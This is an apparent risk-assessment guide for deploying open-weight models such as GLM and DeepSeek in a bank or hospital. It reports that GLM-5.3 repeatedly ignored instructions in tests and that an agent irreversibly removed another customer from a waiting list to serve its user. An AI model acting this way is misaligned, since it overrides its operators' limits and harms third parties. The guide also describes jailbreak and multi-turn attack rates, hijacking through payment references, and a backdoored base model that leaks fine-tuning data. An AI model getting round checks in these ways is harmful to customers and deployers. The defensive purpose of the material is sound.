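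A bank would need the actual rates as well as the ratio. If attacks on the American models succeeded 1% of the time, R1-0528's rate would be 12%, and if they succeeded 5% of the time, it would be 60%. Either rate for R1-0528 might be too high for an assistant that can move money.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026 than one might expect of a Chinese model from these figures. But CAISI used different attacks in the two years, so the results don't measure how much Chinese developers have improved. A safer comparison is with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which CAISI tested alongside GLM-5.2.

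The July results went out of date for anyone who upgraded to GLM-5.3, which NIST says Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement comes from further training after pretraining. Z.ai found that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected during this training, and its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Developers normally also teach refusals and resistance to hijacking at this stage, so the shared base model gives little reason to assume that GLM-5.3 resists hijacking as GLM-5.2 did.

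In tests for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also reports that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

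Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its cautious releases were worthwhile. The Claude models also had Anthropic's full safeguards. Still, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, and the result is consistent with how readily GLM-5.2 helped with exploits.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that Z.ai had described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a bank that hosts GLM-5.3 on its own servers would have to supply its own screening and monitoring.

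GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This could harm a bank even without an attack, because an assistant told "never open a dispute without the customer's consent" may open one anyway. A bank would have to test for this separately from refusals and hijacking.

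### Models that give in during a longer conversation

Many refusal tests send one harmful request and record the reply, but real users can continue the conversation. They may start with innocent questions, split a request into harmless-looking parts, or rephrase it after a refusal. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models both ways for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and used another language model to hold longer conversations with it.

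| Model | Attacks that succeeded in one message | Attacks that succeeded over a conversation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 times |
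| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 times |

The average attack success rate rose from 13% with single messages to 64% over a conversation. Cisco's summary gives the increase across the models as between 2 and 10 times, but its figures work out at 1.7 to 8.5 times. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemma 3 was among the weaker models against single messages but the strongest over a conversation, so a bank that compared only the single-message scores would have ranked it below Qwen3.

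The developer's own results can be accurate and still mislead a deployer. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b refused 96% to 98% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, which Cisco's team considered roughly consistent with their single-message result. But attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded almost 40% of the time, which a deployer would not have expected from either result.

Part of the increase may come from the attacker having more chances. Seven independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 63% of the time, which is close to Cisco's average. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse the same request every time, so this calculation doesn't explain the result. But it shows why a bank shouldn't compare a rate per message with a rate per conversation.

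Cisco attributes the differences between models largely to their developers' priorities. Mistral acknowledged that its model has no moderation mechanisms, Meta expects developers to adapt safety to their own products, and Google put more emphasis on safety. This explanation is plausible, but Google's Gemma model has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Meta's Llama model, and a small model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't follow a complicated conversation. Comparing eight models of such different sizes can't separate the effect of developers' priorities from the effect of model size.

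Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. Its team used the company's own testing product, and Chang and colleagues write that the findings are meant to inform readers of "the value of professional AI security solutions". They also warn that the language model used to judge the attacks may have counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. The conclusion that models are weaker over a conversation is more reliable, because the gap was more than 30 percentage points for seven of the eight models.

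The attacks in this study came mostly from the user, so a bank can't use the scores to judge how well a model resists hijacking. The scores are more relevant to what a persistent customer could get the assistant to say.

### When does a published score apply to a deployment?

An assessor should compare the tested system with the planned one, item by item. The table compares the system in CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2 with an invented bank assistant based on the same model.

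| What to compare | CAISI's test | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it | A copy fine-tuned on the bank's letters |
| Precision | FP8 | 4 bits, to save on hardware |
| System prompt and settings | As Z.ai recommends | The bank's own rules, with less time to think |
| Outside filters | None | A filter on incoming messages |
| Tools | Simulated email, calendar and documents | Account lookups, card freezes and disputes |
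| Hostile text | English-language office material | Payment references, scans and letters in several languages |
| Attacker | Public attacks and a limited automated search | Fraudsters who can practise on their own copy for months |

The bank's filter probably makes the assistant safer than CAISI's result suggests, while fine-tuning, heavier compression and more patient attackers may make it less safe. Nobody has measured these effects together, so the bank can't calculate its own figure from CAISI's. The score is a reason to shortlist GLM-5.2, but it isn't evidence that the finished assistant resists hijacking.

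If the bank uses the published FP8 version with Z.ai's settings and lets it read emails but not send them, the test closely resembles the deployment. The bank can then concentrate on what the test did not cover, such as attacks in the languages its customers use.

System prompts are easy to overlook because engineers change them so often. Adding one sentence, such as "always do what the customer's documents require", could undo much of the model's resistance to hijacking without changing its weights. A bank should therefore record the system prompt with the test results and repeat the relevant tests when the prompt changes.

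The type of attacker matters at least as much as any technical setting. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Chang and colleagues, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fixed attacks often had a success rate of almost zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If a model resists every attack on a public list, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would resist someone with a reason to target a particular bank.

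Scores from different studies are easy to misread as a trend. Cisco got past GLM-4.5-Air's safeguards with 7% of single messages, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber questions, and Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. The three teams used different models, requests and attacks, so these results don't show that the developer's models are getting worse. A bank that wants to know whether an upgrade is safer has to run the same test on both versions.

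### Testing again after fine-tuning

A bank that fine-tunes a model should run its safety tests before and after fine-tuning. The first run also checks the test setup. If the unmodified model does much worse than its published results under the same conditions, the engineers may have used the wrong chat template, and they should check for this before attributing poor results to the fine-tuning.

Comparing the two models' answers to each request is more informative than comparing their total refusals. Suppose the bank sends the same 300 harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original refuses 290 and the fine-tuned model refuses 269, a drop from about 97% to 90%. Of the 300 requests, 25 changed from a refusal to an answer and 4 changed the other way. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of these 29 changes would have been equally likely to go in either direction,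 and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 4 would occur only about once in 10,000 tests. So the bank can be confident that fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, and the engineers can read the 25 new answers to find out how serious the damage is.

The bank should also rerun the hijacking tests, even if refusals haven't changed. Its training examples might include letters containing customer requests, paired with ideal responses in which the model carries them out. A model could learn from these to carry out any request in a letter, including one that a fraudster has added to someone else's document. The refusal test wouldn't detect this, because the requests aren't harmful in themselves.

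If the results are worse, the engineers can add examples of suitable refusals to the training data and train the model again. This reduced but did not fully repair the damage in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, so the new version needs the same tests. The engineers could instead leave the weights unchanged and put the bank's letters in the prompt as reference material. That preserves the developer's safety tuning, but any of the letters could contain a hidden instruction.

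## Where does the data go when an open model is used?

If a bank puts its customers' messages in the prompt, whoever runs the model receives them. Suppose a customer writes to her bank's assistant: "I'm Elena Ruiz. Someone stole my card in Lyon and I need cash for insulin." The bank's software adds its own instructions, her recent transactions and the earlier conversation, then sends everything to the model. The request contains her name, location and spending, and it strongly suggests a health condition the bank never asked about.

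The model might be DeepSeek V4 Pro. The bank can send requests to DeepSeek, send them to another company that runs the same weights, or run the weights itself. "Open" only means that anyone can download the weights, so where Elena's message goes depends on which arrangement the bank uses.

### DeepSeek's own service

Messages sent to DeepSeek's hosted service go to China. According to its privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026), the company stores personal data there and keeps users' input for as long as they have an account. It may use that input to train its models and share it with public authorities. But the policy does not cover people who, like Elena, use another company's product built on DeepSeek's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model.

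Elena's data falls under the API terms from DeepSeek (2025), which make the bank the "controller", the party that decides how to use personal data and is responsible for it. The bank has to tell her what happens to her data, have a legal basis for sending it to DeepSeek, and respond if she asks for its deletion. The terms don't specify how long DeepSeek keeps her message. Chinese law governs the terms, and any lawsuit goes to a court where DeepSeek is registered. The terms also limit DeepSeek's liability to the fees the bank used in the previous 12 months, so a bank that used €20,000 could recover at most that amount, however many customers a leak affected.

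DeepSeek also caches prompts temporarily, which means it saves the model's intermediate calculations to reuse if a later request starts with the same text. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* explains that this happens on disk by default for every API request and covers both the user's input and the model's reply. DeepSeek usually clears a cache within hours or days of its last use. Moonshot AI keeps each customer organisation's cache separate, but customers can't clear it themselves, so a bank that promised to delete messages immediately could not keep that promise on Moonshot's service.

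### Another company's servers

If the bank uses a third-party host, the model's developer normally receives none of its data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer can't read customers' prompts, replies or logs. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that AWS's model service doesn't store prompts and replies or train on them, and that it checks for abuse automatically, without human access. For models it hosts in a similar way, Microsoft describes itself as the "data processor", which means it handles the data on the customer's behalf.

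What is stored can depend on the feature as well as the host. On some of its other model services, Microsoft stores message history, and its staff may analyse prompts for signs of abuse. An engineer who turns on conversation history could therefore change what the host keeps without changing the model. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* lists 14 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, for which it caches prompts automatically.

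These are the hosts' own descriptions, and a bank can't inspect their data centres to check them, so it has to rely on its contract and on outside auditors.

Which country's law applies depends on who runs the server as well as where it is. If an American company hosts the model in Frankfurt, EU data protection law covers Elena's message, but American authorities can also use the 2018 CLOUD Act to order the company to hand over data it controls abroad. A European host would avoid most of this overlap.

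### On the bank's own machines

With self-hosting, a message doesn't pass through the developer or an outside host. If the bank owns the servers and they are in Madrid, Spanish and EU law apply and nobody in China receives the message. If the bank rents the machines, the cloud company is still involved. In either case, the message may end up in several places.

| Copy | What it may contain | Who may be able to read it | What can go wrong |
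|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The full message and reply | Engineers and support staff | Someone turns on detailed logging to fix a fault and forgets to turn it off |
| Cache | Calculations made from the message | Server administrators | The cache lasts longer than the bank's deletion rules allow |
| Retrieval database | Searchable passages from customers' letters | Anyone whose question brings up a passage | The search ignores who may read the original letter |
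| Telemetry (reports that software sends to its makers) | Usage figures, sometimes error messages | The software's developers | Nobody checks the default settings |
| Backup | Any of the above | Backup administrators | Staff restore a backup and a deleted message returns |

The retrieval database, which an assistant searches for relevant passages to add to the prompt, needs particular care. If the bank puts all its complaint letters in one database, a branch employee who asks about card theft in France might receive Elena's letter, even though the complaints system would have blocked the employee from opening it. The search has to check the employee's permissions before the passage reaches the model, because nobody can rely on a model to keep part of its prompt secret.

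Telemetry is often harmless. The inference software vLLM, for example, sends anonymous statistics about hardware and model types by default. It doesn't send prompts, and operators can turn the reporting off. A bank can protect itself more generally by blocking all outgoing connections that the model server doesn't need. This also makes it harder for a hijacked assistant to send data to an attacker.

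### DeepSeek's exposed database

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz took only minutes to find one of DeepSeek's own databases open to the internet without a password (Fortune, 31 January 2025). It held more than a million lines of logs dating from 6 January, including users' chats and secret access keys in plain text. Anyone who found the database could have controlled it as well as read it. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem.

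Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from the publicity, but DeepSeek's quick fix supports its account. The size of the leak is less clear, because one conversation can produce many log lines and the million lines may come from far fewer chats. Wiz also limited its searches for ethical reasons and doesn't report whether anyone else had copied the data.

The exposure affected DeepSeek's service, not people who ran its weights on their own machines, and no test of the weights could have revealed it. But a bank that hosts the model itself could leave its own log database open in the same way, and might not have a security firm such as Wiz looking for the mistake.

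### Privacy regulators and the DeepSeek app

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that on 28 January it asked DeepSeek how it handled data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was no longer in Italian app stores but that existing users could still log in through the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its objections included the storage of data in China, a privacy policy available only in English, and no representative in the EU.

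South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud platform belonging to ByteDance, as The Asia Business Daily reported. Even users who knew that DeepSeek stored data in China might not have expected another company to receive it. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the regulator recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the transferred prompts and appoint a local representative. DeepSeek blocked further transfers, let users opt out of training, and resumed downloads within ten weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

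In *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information declared DeepSeek's transfer of users' data to China unlawful. The GDPR requires special safeguards when personal data goes to a country that the EU hasn't recognised as providing adequate protection. DeepSeek had not convinced the commissioner that it met this requirement, partly because Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies. In June 2025 the commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both declined to remove it.

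Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, accepts the concern but disputes the legal argument. When Europeans use the app, DeepSeek collects their data directly, which EU privacy regulators say in their guidelines is not a "transfer" under the GDPR. DeepSeek would still have to comply with the GDPR's other requirements, including those on security.

This argument is of little help to Elena's bank. If the bank collects her message in Madrid and sends it to DeepSeek, a European organisation is exporting the data, which is the ordinary case the transfer rules cover. The bank would have to show that her data was adequately protected in China.

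All three regulators acted against DeepSeek's service, not its weights. Christakis reports that Italy's ban was still in force a year later, but a hospital in Milan could download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers without breaching the ban.

### Model servers left open to the internet

Many people host their own models with Ollama, a program that makes this easy. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint search with the company Censys that found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

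Those hosts were not all online at once. More than a third appeared only once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 21,100 exposed hosts on a single day in about September 2025. The single-day figure better estimates how many servers a stranger could reach at a given moment, while the larger total shows how many were exposed at some point. Both figures are about a year old.

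We can't calculate how often organisations that self-host models leave their servers exposed, because scanners can't count the servers that are properly closed. More than half of the exposed hosts were on telecom networks that include home internet connections, so many probably belonged to hobbyists.

Opening an Ollama server to the internet lets strangers use the owner's hardware for free, though it doesn't necessarily reveal earlier conversations. Strangers may also be able to reach private documents. SentinelLABS saw signs that some servers had retrieval databases and warns that a stranger could ask such a system to summarise a project plan or list the passwords in its files.

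SentinelLABS also found that 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call tools, which it considers the most serious risk when a server has no access control. That figure may overstate the danger, because a model can support tool calls even if no one has connected a tool to it.

An organisation should scan its own internet addresses for model servers, including any that a department installed without telling the security team. A server without a password is harmless on an isolated laboratory machine, but becomes a serious problem if someone later connects the machine to a network and adds patients' letters.

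### How records get into the weights

An organisation can find a message stored in a log or retrieval database. Fine-tuning can also put the same information into the model's weights, where it is harder to find.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 5,000 discharge letters. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each actual next token in the letters. Most of what the model learns is useful and general, such as how doctors begin a letter or abbreviate a diagnosis. But no general rule predicts one patient's address or unusual combination of illnesses, so the model can predict those details well only by memorising them. Repeated training on the same letters makes memorisation more likely.

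Researchers first demonstrated this with text from pretraining. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. Memorised text isn't always easy to extract, though. The same year, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on hospital notes and could not recover meaningful patient information with simple methods. They warned that better methods might succeed. A hospital therefore can't assume that its tuned model contains all of its letters or none of them.

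In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. Until the hospital has good evidence that the tuned file meets this standard, it should protect the file as it protects the letters.

If a patient asks the hospital to delete her data, staff can remove her letter from the records and the training set, but they can't find and erase it in the model's weights. The most reliable remedy is to fine-tune the original model again without her letter. Staff also have to delete the old fine-tuned version, including its backups and quantised copies. If they used LoRA, they can discard the added weights and keep the original ones. Unlearning the letter from the existing weights would be quicker, but it is still too easy to undo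 to be reliable.

Regulators can also order an organisation to destroy a model. Christakis notes that South Korea's regulator has ordered this for models that companies trained on unlawfully obtained data.

For most purposes, the hospital would do better to keep facts about individual patients in a retrieval database and use fine-tuning only to teach style and terminology. A patient's letter is much easier to delete from a database than from fine-tuned weights, and the hospital can limit searches to the records each staff member is allowed to see. With fine-tuned weights, it can't give a consultant access to a record while withholding it from a receptionist who uses the same model.

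### Recovering training data through a tampered base model

Someone who publishes a base model could also tamper with it so that it later reveals the data other people used to fine-tune it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* by putting a backdoor in four Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting company might, using 5,000 examples from either a public dataset of general instructions or one that included financial questions.

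Under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 training queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% in an ideal case where the attacker already knew every word a query could begin with. The backdoor also survived quantisation and LoRA. General benchmarks did not reveal the tampering, and one score improved slightly.

The attack depends on three assumptions:

- The attacker published the base model that the victim chose.
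- The attacker can send requests to the victim's finished model and read the replies.
- The victim's training software taught the model to predict the users' queries as well as the answers, which Zhang and colleagues say is the default in several popular tools.

When a bank hosts an open model itself, the model's developer receives no data through its own servers. But if the bank offers the model to the public as an assistant, the developer's staff could open an account and ask the assistant questions like any other customer. Self-hosting doesn't protect the bank from this kind of access. An internal tool with no outside users is much less exposed.

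The bank can challenge the third assumption by training only on the answers. Training then no longer pushes the model to memorise queries, but answers can contain private information too. If the hospital trains a model to write discharge letters, for example, the letters are the answers. The experiments measured how well an attacker could recover queries, so they don't show how much of such letters an attacker could get.

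The bank can also limit the number of requests. The researchers generated 2,000 replies for each opening word they tried, so even 50 words would require up to 100,000 replies. A customer who sent that many messages should attract attention, although an attacker could spread the messages over many accounts.

Other defences did less well. Testing whether a model is unusually likely to repeat its training data can expose a careless attacker, but not one who chose an obscure trigger. Training for longer sometimes made the data easier to recover. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

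An untampered model was not completely safe either. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers recovered 39.6% of the queries from the tampered version and 9.1%, or about 455 out of 5,000, from the ordinary one. Some of those 455 may have been short, common questions that a model could produce without having memorised them, so the same rate might not apply to long medical letters. A hospital would still have good reason to test its own model before allowing outsiders to use it.

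The researchers did the tampering themselves, as in the earlier backdoor experiments, so the study is not evidence that Alibaba, Meta or anyone else has stolen data this way.

### When sharing a model becomes a data breach

Researchers and hospitals often handle data under quite different rules, even when they use the same training software.

| | University research | Hospital service |
|---|---|---|
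| Source of data | Public text, or records that participants agreed to share | Records that patients provided to get treatment |
| Review | An ethics committee considers the project before it starts | Privacy and security staff remain responsible while the service runs |
| Purpose | The question in the approved plan | Treatment, and other uses only where the law allows them |
| Retention | Often long, so that others can check the result | Only as long as the purpose or the law requires |
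| Access | The research team, and sometimes the public | Authorised staff, with a log of who opened what |
| Fine-tuned model | Often published | Confidential unless tests support releasing it |

The university group can fine-tune Qwen on public exam questions and upload the result, called a checkpoint, to Hugging Face. Other researchers can then repeat the experiment and look for mistakes. If the model outputs a question it has memorised, it exposes only text that was already public.

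Suppose a hospital's data team fine-tunes Qwen on discharge letters and publishes the checkpoint online, perhaps because a medical journal encourages authors to share their models. Strangers can download it and try to extract patients' details on their own machines, as many times as they like, and the hospital will have no log of their attempts. The uploaded folder might also contain a sample of the training letters, left over from a test. Deleting the page the next morning won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

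If the file reveals personal data, the hospital has disclosed it without authority, which is a data breach even though nobody broke into its systems. Under the GDPR, the hospital has to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. American health privacy rules start from a stricter presumption, that an improper disclosure of patient data is a breach unless the hospital can demonstrate a low probability that the data has been compromised. An engineer cannot demonstrate this by trying a few prompts and getting no names back.

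PhysioNet, which distributes the widely used MIMIC collection of hospital records, asks researchers to treat models trained on those records as sensitive and to share them only under the same agreement as the records. A hospital that wants others to check its work could use a similar arrangement, or publish the training code with invented letters and keep the tuned weights private.

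## How does an assessor reach a decision on a particular deployment?

Suppose a bank's product team wants to deploy an assistant built on GLM-5.2, and the assessor has to approve it, approve it with limits or reject it. The bank and its figures are invented, but the procedure would suit most organisations that run an open-weight model on real data.

### Stating the use and drawing the boundary

"An AI assistant for customer messages" is too vague to assess. After some questions, the team agrees on a more specific description. The assistant will answer about 50,000 written questions a day, in Spanish and English, from logged-in customers about their own accounts. It will look up transactions, freeze cards and open disputes, and the team would like it to send payments too. It won't give investment advice or decide who gets an overdraft.

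The exclusions are as important as the rest. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, recommends stating an agent's role, scope and "non-goals" in its system prompt. But a model can fail to follow its prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to assume that outsiders will see the prompt, and to put the logic in code. If the assistant must never grant an overdraft, the bank should not give it a tool for granting one.

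The assessor then decides what the assessment covers. A sensible boundary includes anything that could change what a customer is told or what happens to an account. Moia and colleagues count the user interface, databases and processing software as parts of a language model system. For the bank, the assessment also covers the weights, chat template, system prompt, filters, account tools and the staff who approve requests. The assessor leaves out the payment system because it has its own assessment, but records what the bank assumes about it, such as that it enforces each customer's daily limit.

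### What the assistant can read and do

The assessor asks who could have written each thing the assistant reads. Customers write the messages, but strangers can write the payment references, the attached documents and anything the assistant copies from them into its notes. Only the bank's help pages come entirely from its staff.

The assessor also lists every action, with the worst result if someone hijacks the assistant.

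| Action | Worst plausible result | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up transactions | A misleading answer about the customer's own account | Usually, with a correction |
| Freeze a card | A traveller can't pay for a hotel or medicine | The freeze, but not the bad night |
| Open a dispute | A false claim against a shop | Usually |
| Send a reply | The customer follows a fraudster's instructions | No |
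| Send a payment | The money is gone | Seldom |

The most dangerous combination is reading strangers' text and sending payments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends that no single run of an agent should have both unrestricted access to files or memory and an unrestricted way to send things out. The bank can't stop customers from receiving payment references, so it has to restrict the agent's ability to send payments.

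### How strong is the evidence?

Three grades of evidence are enough. Grade 1 is a claim by the developer or a supplier. Grade 2 is a published test of the same or a closely related model or service in somebody else's set-up. Grade 3 is a test of the configuration the bank will actually deploy. If there is no evidence, the assessor writes "unknown".

| | Provenance | Safety tuning | Data handling |
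|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1: claim | The model card names the developer and base model | The model card says the model resists malicious instructions | The host says it stores no prompts |
| Grade 2: published test | Researchers compared the released weights with known models | CAISI tried to hijack the published model | An outside auditor examined the host |
| Grade 3: test of the deployed configuration | Hashes of the files on the live servers match a trusted reference | Testers attacked the finished assistant, with its tools and prompts | Staff sent messages from an invented customer, then searched logs, caches and backups for her name |

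Each question needs its own grade, because a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026. Markovic reports that the guidance is to "establish provenance before behavior", since tests show how a file behaves but not what it is. If a model comes without a signature, the companies want its integrity recorded as an open risk. Markovic also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, causing it to disclose a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

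For the bank's assistant, the file's identity gets grade 3 because the hashes match. The training data stays at grade 1 because nobody outside Z.ai can check it. A search for the invented customer's name finds it in a forgotten debugging log. Data handling reaches grade 3 after the engineers fix the problem and repeat the search.

The grade for resistance to hijacking starts at 2, based on CAISI's work. The bank then tries 150 attacks on the finished assistant, and none succeeds. Dividing 3 by 150 gives an upper bound of about 2% on the success rate of attacks like these.

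That is grade 3 evidence, but it may still be poor if the testers only used attacks from a public list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks. The more than 500 participants in their online contest found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another, although fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power, so these are worst-case results, but a patient fraudster with open weights can get quite close to the worst case. At least some of the bank's 150 attacks should therefore come from a tester who knows how its defences work and can keep adjusting them in response.

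How much evidence the bank needs depends on the action. A published test might be enough for a tool that suggests wording to staff. For an action that nobody can undo, the assessor should want grade 3 evidence and a safeguard that still works if the evidence is wrong.

### Choosing controls outside the model

A compensating control is a safeguard outside the model that limits harm when the model can't be trusted. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, expects developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection. It says deployers can draw on established security practices, such as isolating agents, limiting their access and monitoring them. Its members have an interest in giving deployers part of the work, but dividing it this way makes sense for open-weight models, because the developer can't control the bank's servers.

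| Control | Threat it answers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | A hijacked or backdoored model sends data to an attacker's server | Data can still leave in a reply |
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | A hijacked assistant reaches other customers' accounts | Attackers can misuse the access that remains |
| Human approval of transactions | Fraudulent or mistaken payments | People get tired and can be fooled |
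| Input filter | Known attacks in messages and documents | Attackers can reword them |
| Output filter | Fraudulent links, leaked card numbers | It misses harmful advice in ordinary words |
| Treating output as untrusted | The model's text triggers a forbidden action or runs as code | Somebody has to write a rule for every action |
| Logging | Misuse that nobody would otherwise notice or be able to investigate | It records harm without preventing it |
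| Rollback to an earlier version | A faulty update | It can't bring back money or unsend a message |

Treating the model's output as untrusted probably improves this assistant's security the most. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a model's outputs as proposals that must pass fixed checks before they take effect. If the assistant proposes to pay €900 to a new account, ordinary software checks who is logged in, whether the bank allows this kind of payment and whether the amount is within the limit, and nothing the model writes can override those checks.

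The bank still needs this even if the customer has to confirm each payment in the app. A hijacked assistant could tell her to move her savings to a "safe account", and she might confirm the payment because she trusts her bank. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) similarly argues that even a strong payment system needs a separate check of the model's proposed transactions against the operator's own policy.

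There is some evidence that fixed checks work. A tool called Progent, which checks an agent's actions against set rules, was tested on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model run on the testers' own hardware. It reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack designed to get round it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The results are encouraging, but they come from one weak model and one attack template. The testers didn't try a stronger attack that uses the model's weights, which a fraudster with a copy of the bank's model could mount.

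Least privilege has to apply to every request, because permissions can go stale. In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies described a hypothetical case much like the bank's in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A customer support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those permissions to change accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the bank's tools checked the logged-in customer's rights on every request, the stale permissions would be useless to an attacker.

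The value of human approval also depends on how it is set up. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* adds that each approval should cover a limited action for a limited time, and that approvals don't replace fixed rules. The staff member approving a payment should see the payee, amount and reason, preferably from the bank's records rather than the assistant's summary. The bank can measure how well approval works by adding harmless fake requests to the queue and counting how many the staff approve.

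Filters are cheap and worth having, but an input filter is weak as a final safeguard. Some output filters are more dependable because they work without detecting an attack. The bank's filter removes every web address and phone number that isn't on its own list, so a fraudster can't easily use a reply to send customers to a fake help desk.

The six agencies advise denying agents write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent can't conceal what it did. Rollback needs an approved earlier version and someone authorised to switch to it, even at night, but it won't undo what the assistant has already done. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and couldn't reverse the change. Holding payments to new payees for a few hours would give the bank time to cancel some of them.

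These controls can also block legitimate tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends testing whether they let such tasks through as well as whether they stop attacks. If the assistant keeps refusing to explain honest payments because their references look suspicious, customers will phone the bank instead.

### What would hijacked messages cost?

The bank handles 50,000 messages a day, or 18.25 million a year. Suppose that one in 10,000 involves a hostile instruction and that 2% of these attacks succeed, the highest rate consistent with the bank's test. That gives 1,825 attacks a year, of which 36.5 succeed.

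Suppose each successful hijack costs €4,000, including the investigation, if the assistant can move money, and an average of €300 if it can only send replies. The €300 covers correcting bad information and compensating the occasional customer who acted on it. If the assistant only drafts replies, assume staff read every draft and catch 90% of the bad ones.

The assessor also considers a large attack over a single weekend. A fraudster practises on a private copy of the model until an attack works half the time, then gets 2,000 hostile instructions to the assistant before anybody notices, resulting in 1,000 successful hijacks. The bank thinks there is a one in ten chance of such an attack in any year.

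| | Can move money | Can only reply | Can only draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, per year | €146,000 | €10,950 | €1,095 |
| One bad weekend | €4 million | €300,000 | €30,000 |
| Expected loss per year | €546,000 | €40,950 | €4,095 |

The last row adds a tenth of the loss from the bad weekend to the loss from ordinary attacks. If the assistant can move money, almost three quarters of the expected loss comes from the bad weekend, which will probably not happen this year. A year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the payment tool is safe.

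These inputs are little better than guesses, but the comparison is more reliable than the totals. If attacks are five times as common as assumed, all three losses grow fivefold, and an assistant that can move money still costs about 13 times as much as one that can only reply. The real ratio is probably higher, because fraudsters will try harder to attack an assistant that can send them money.

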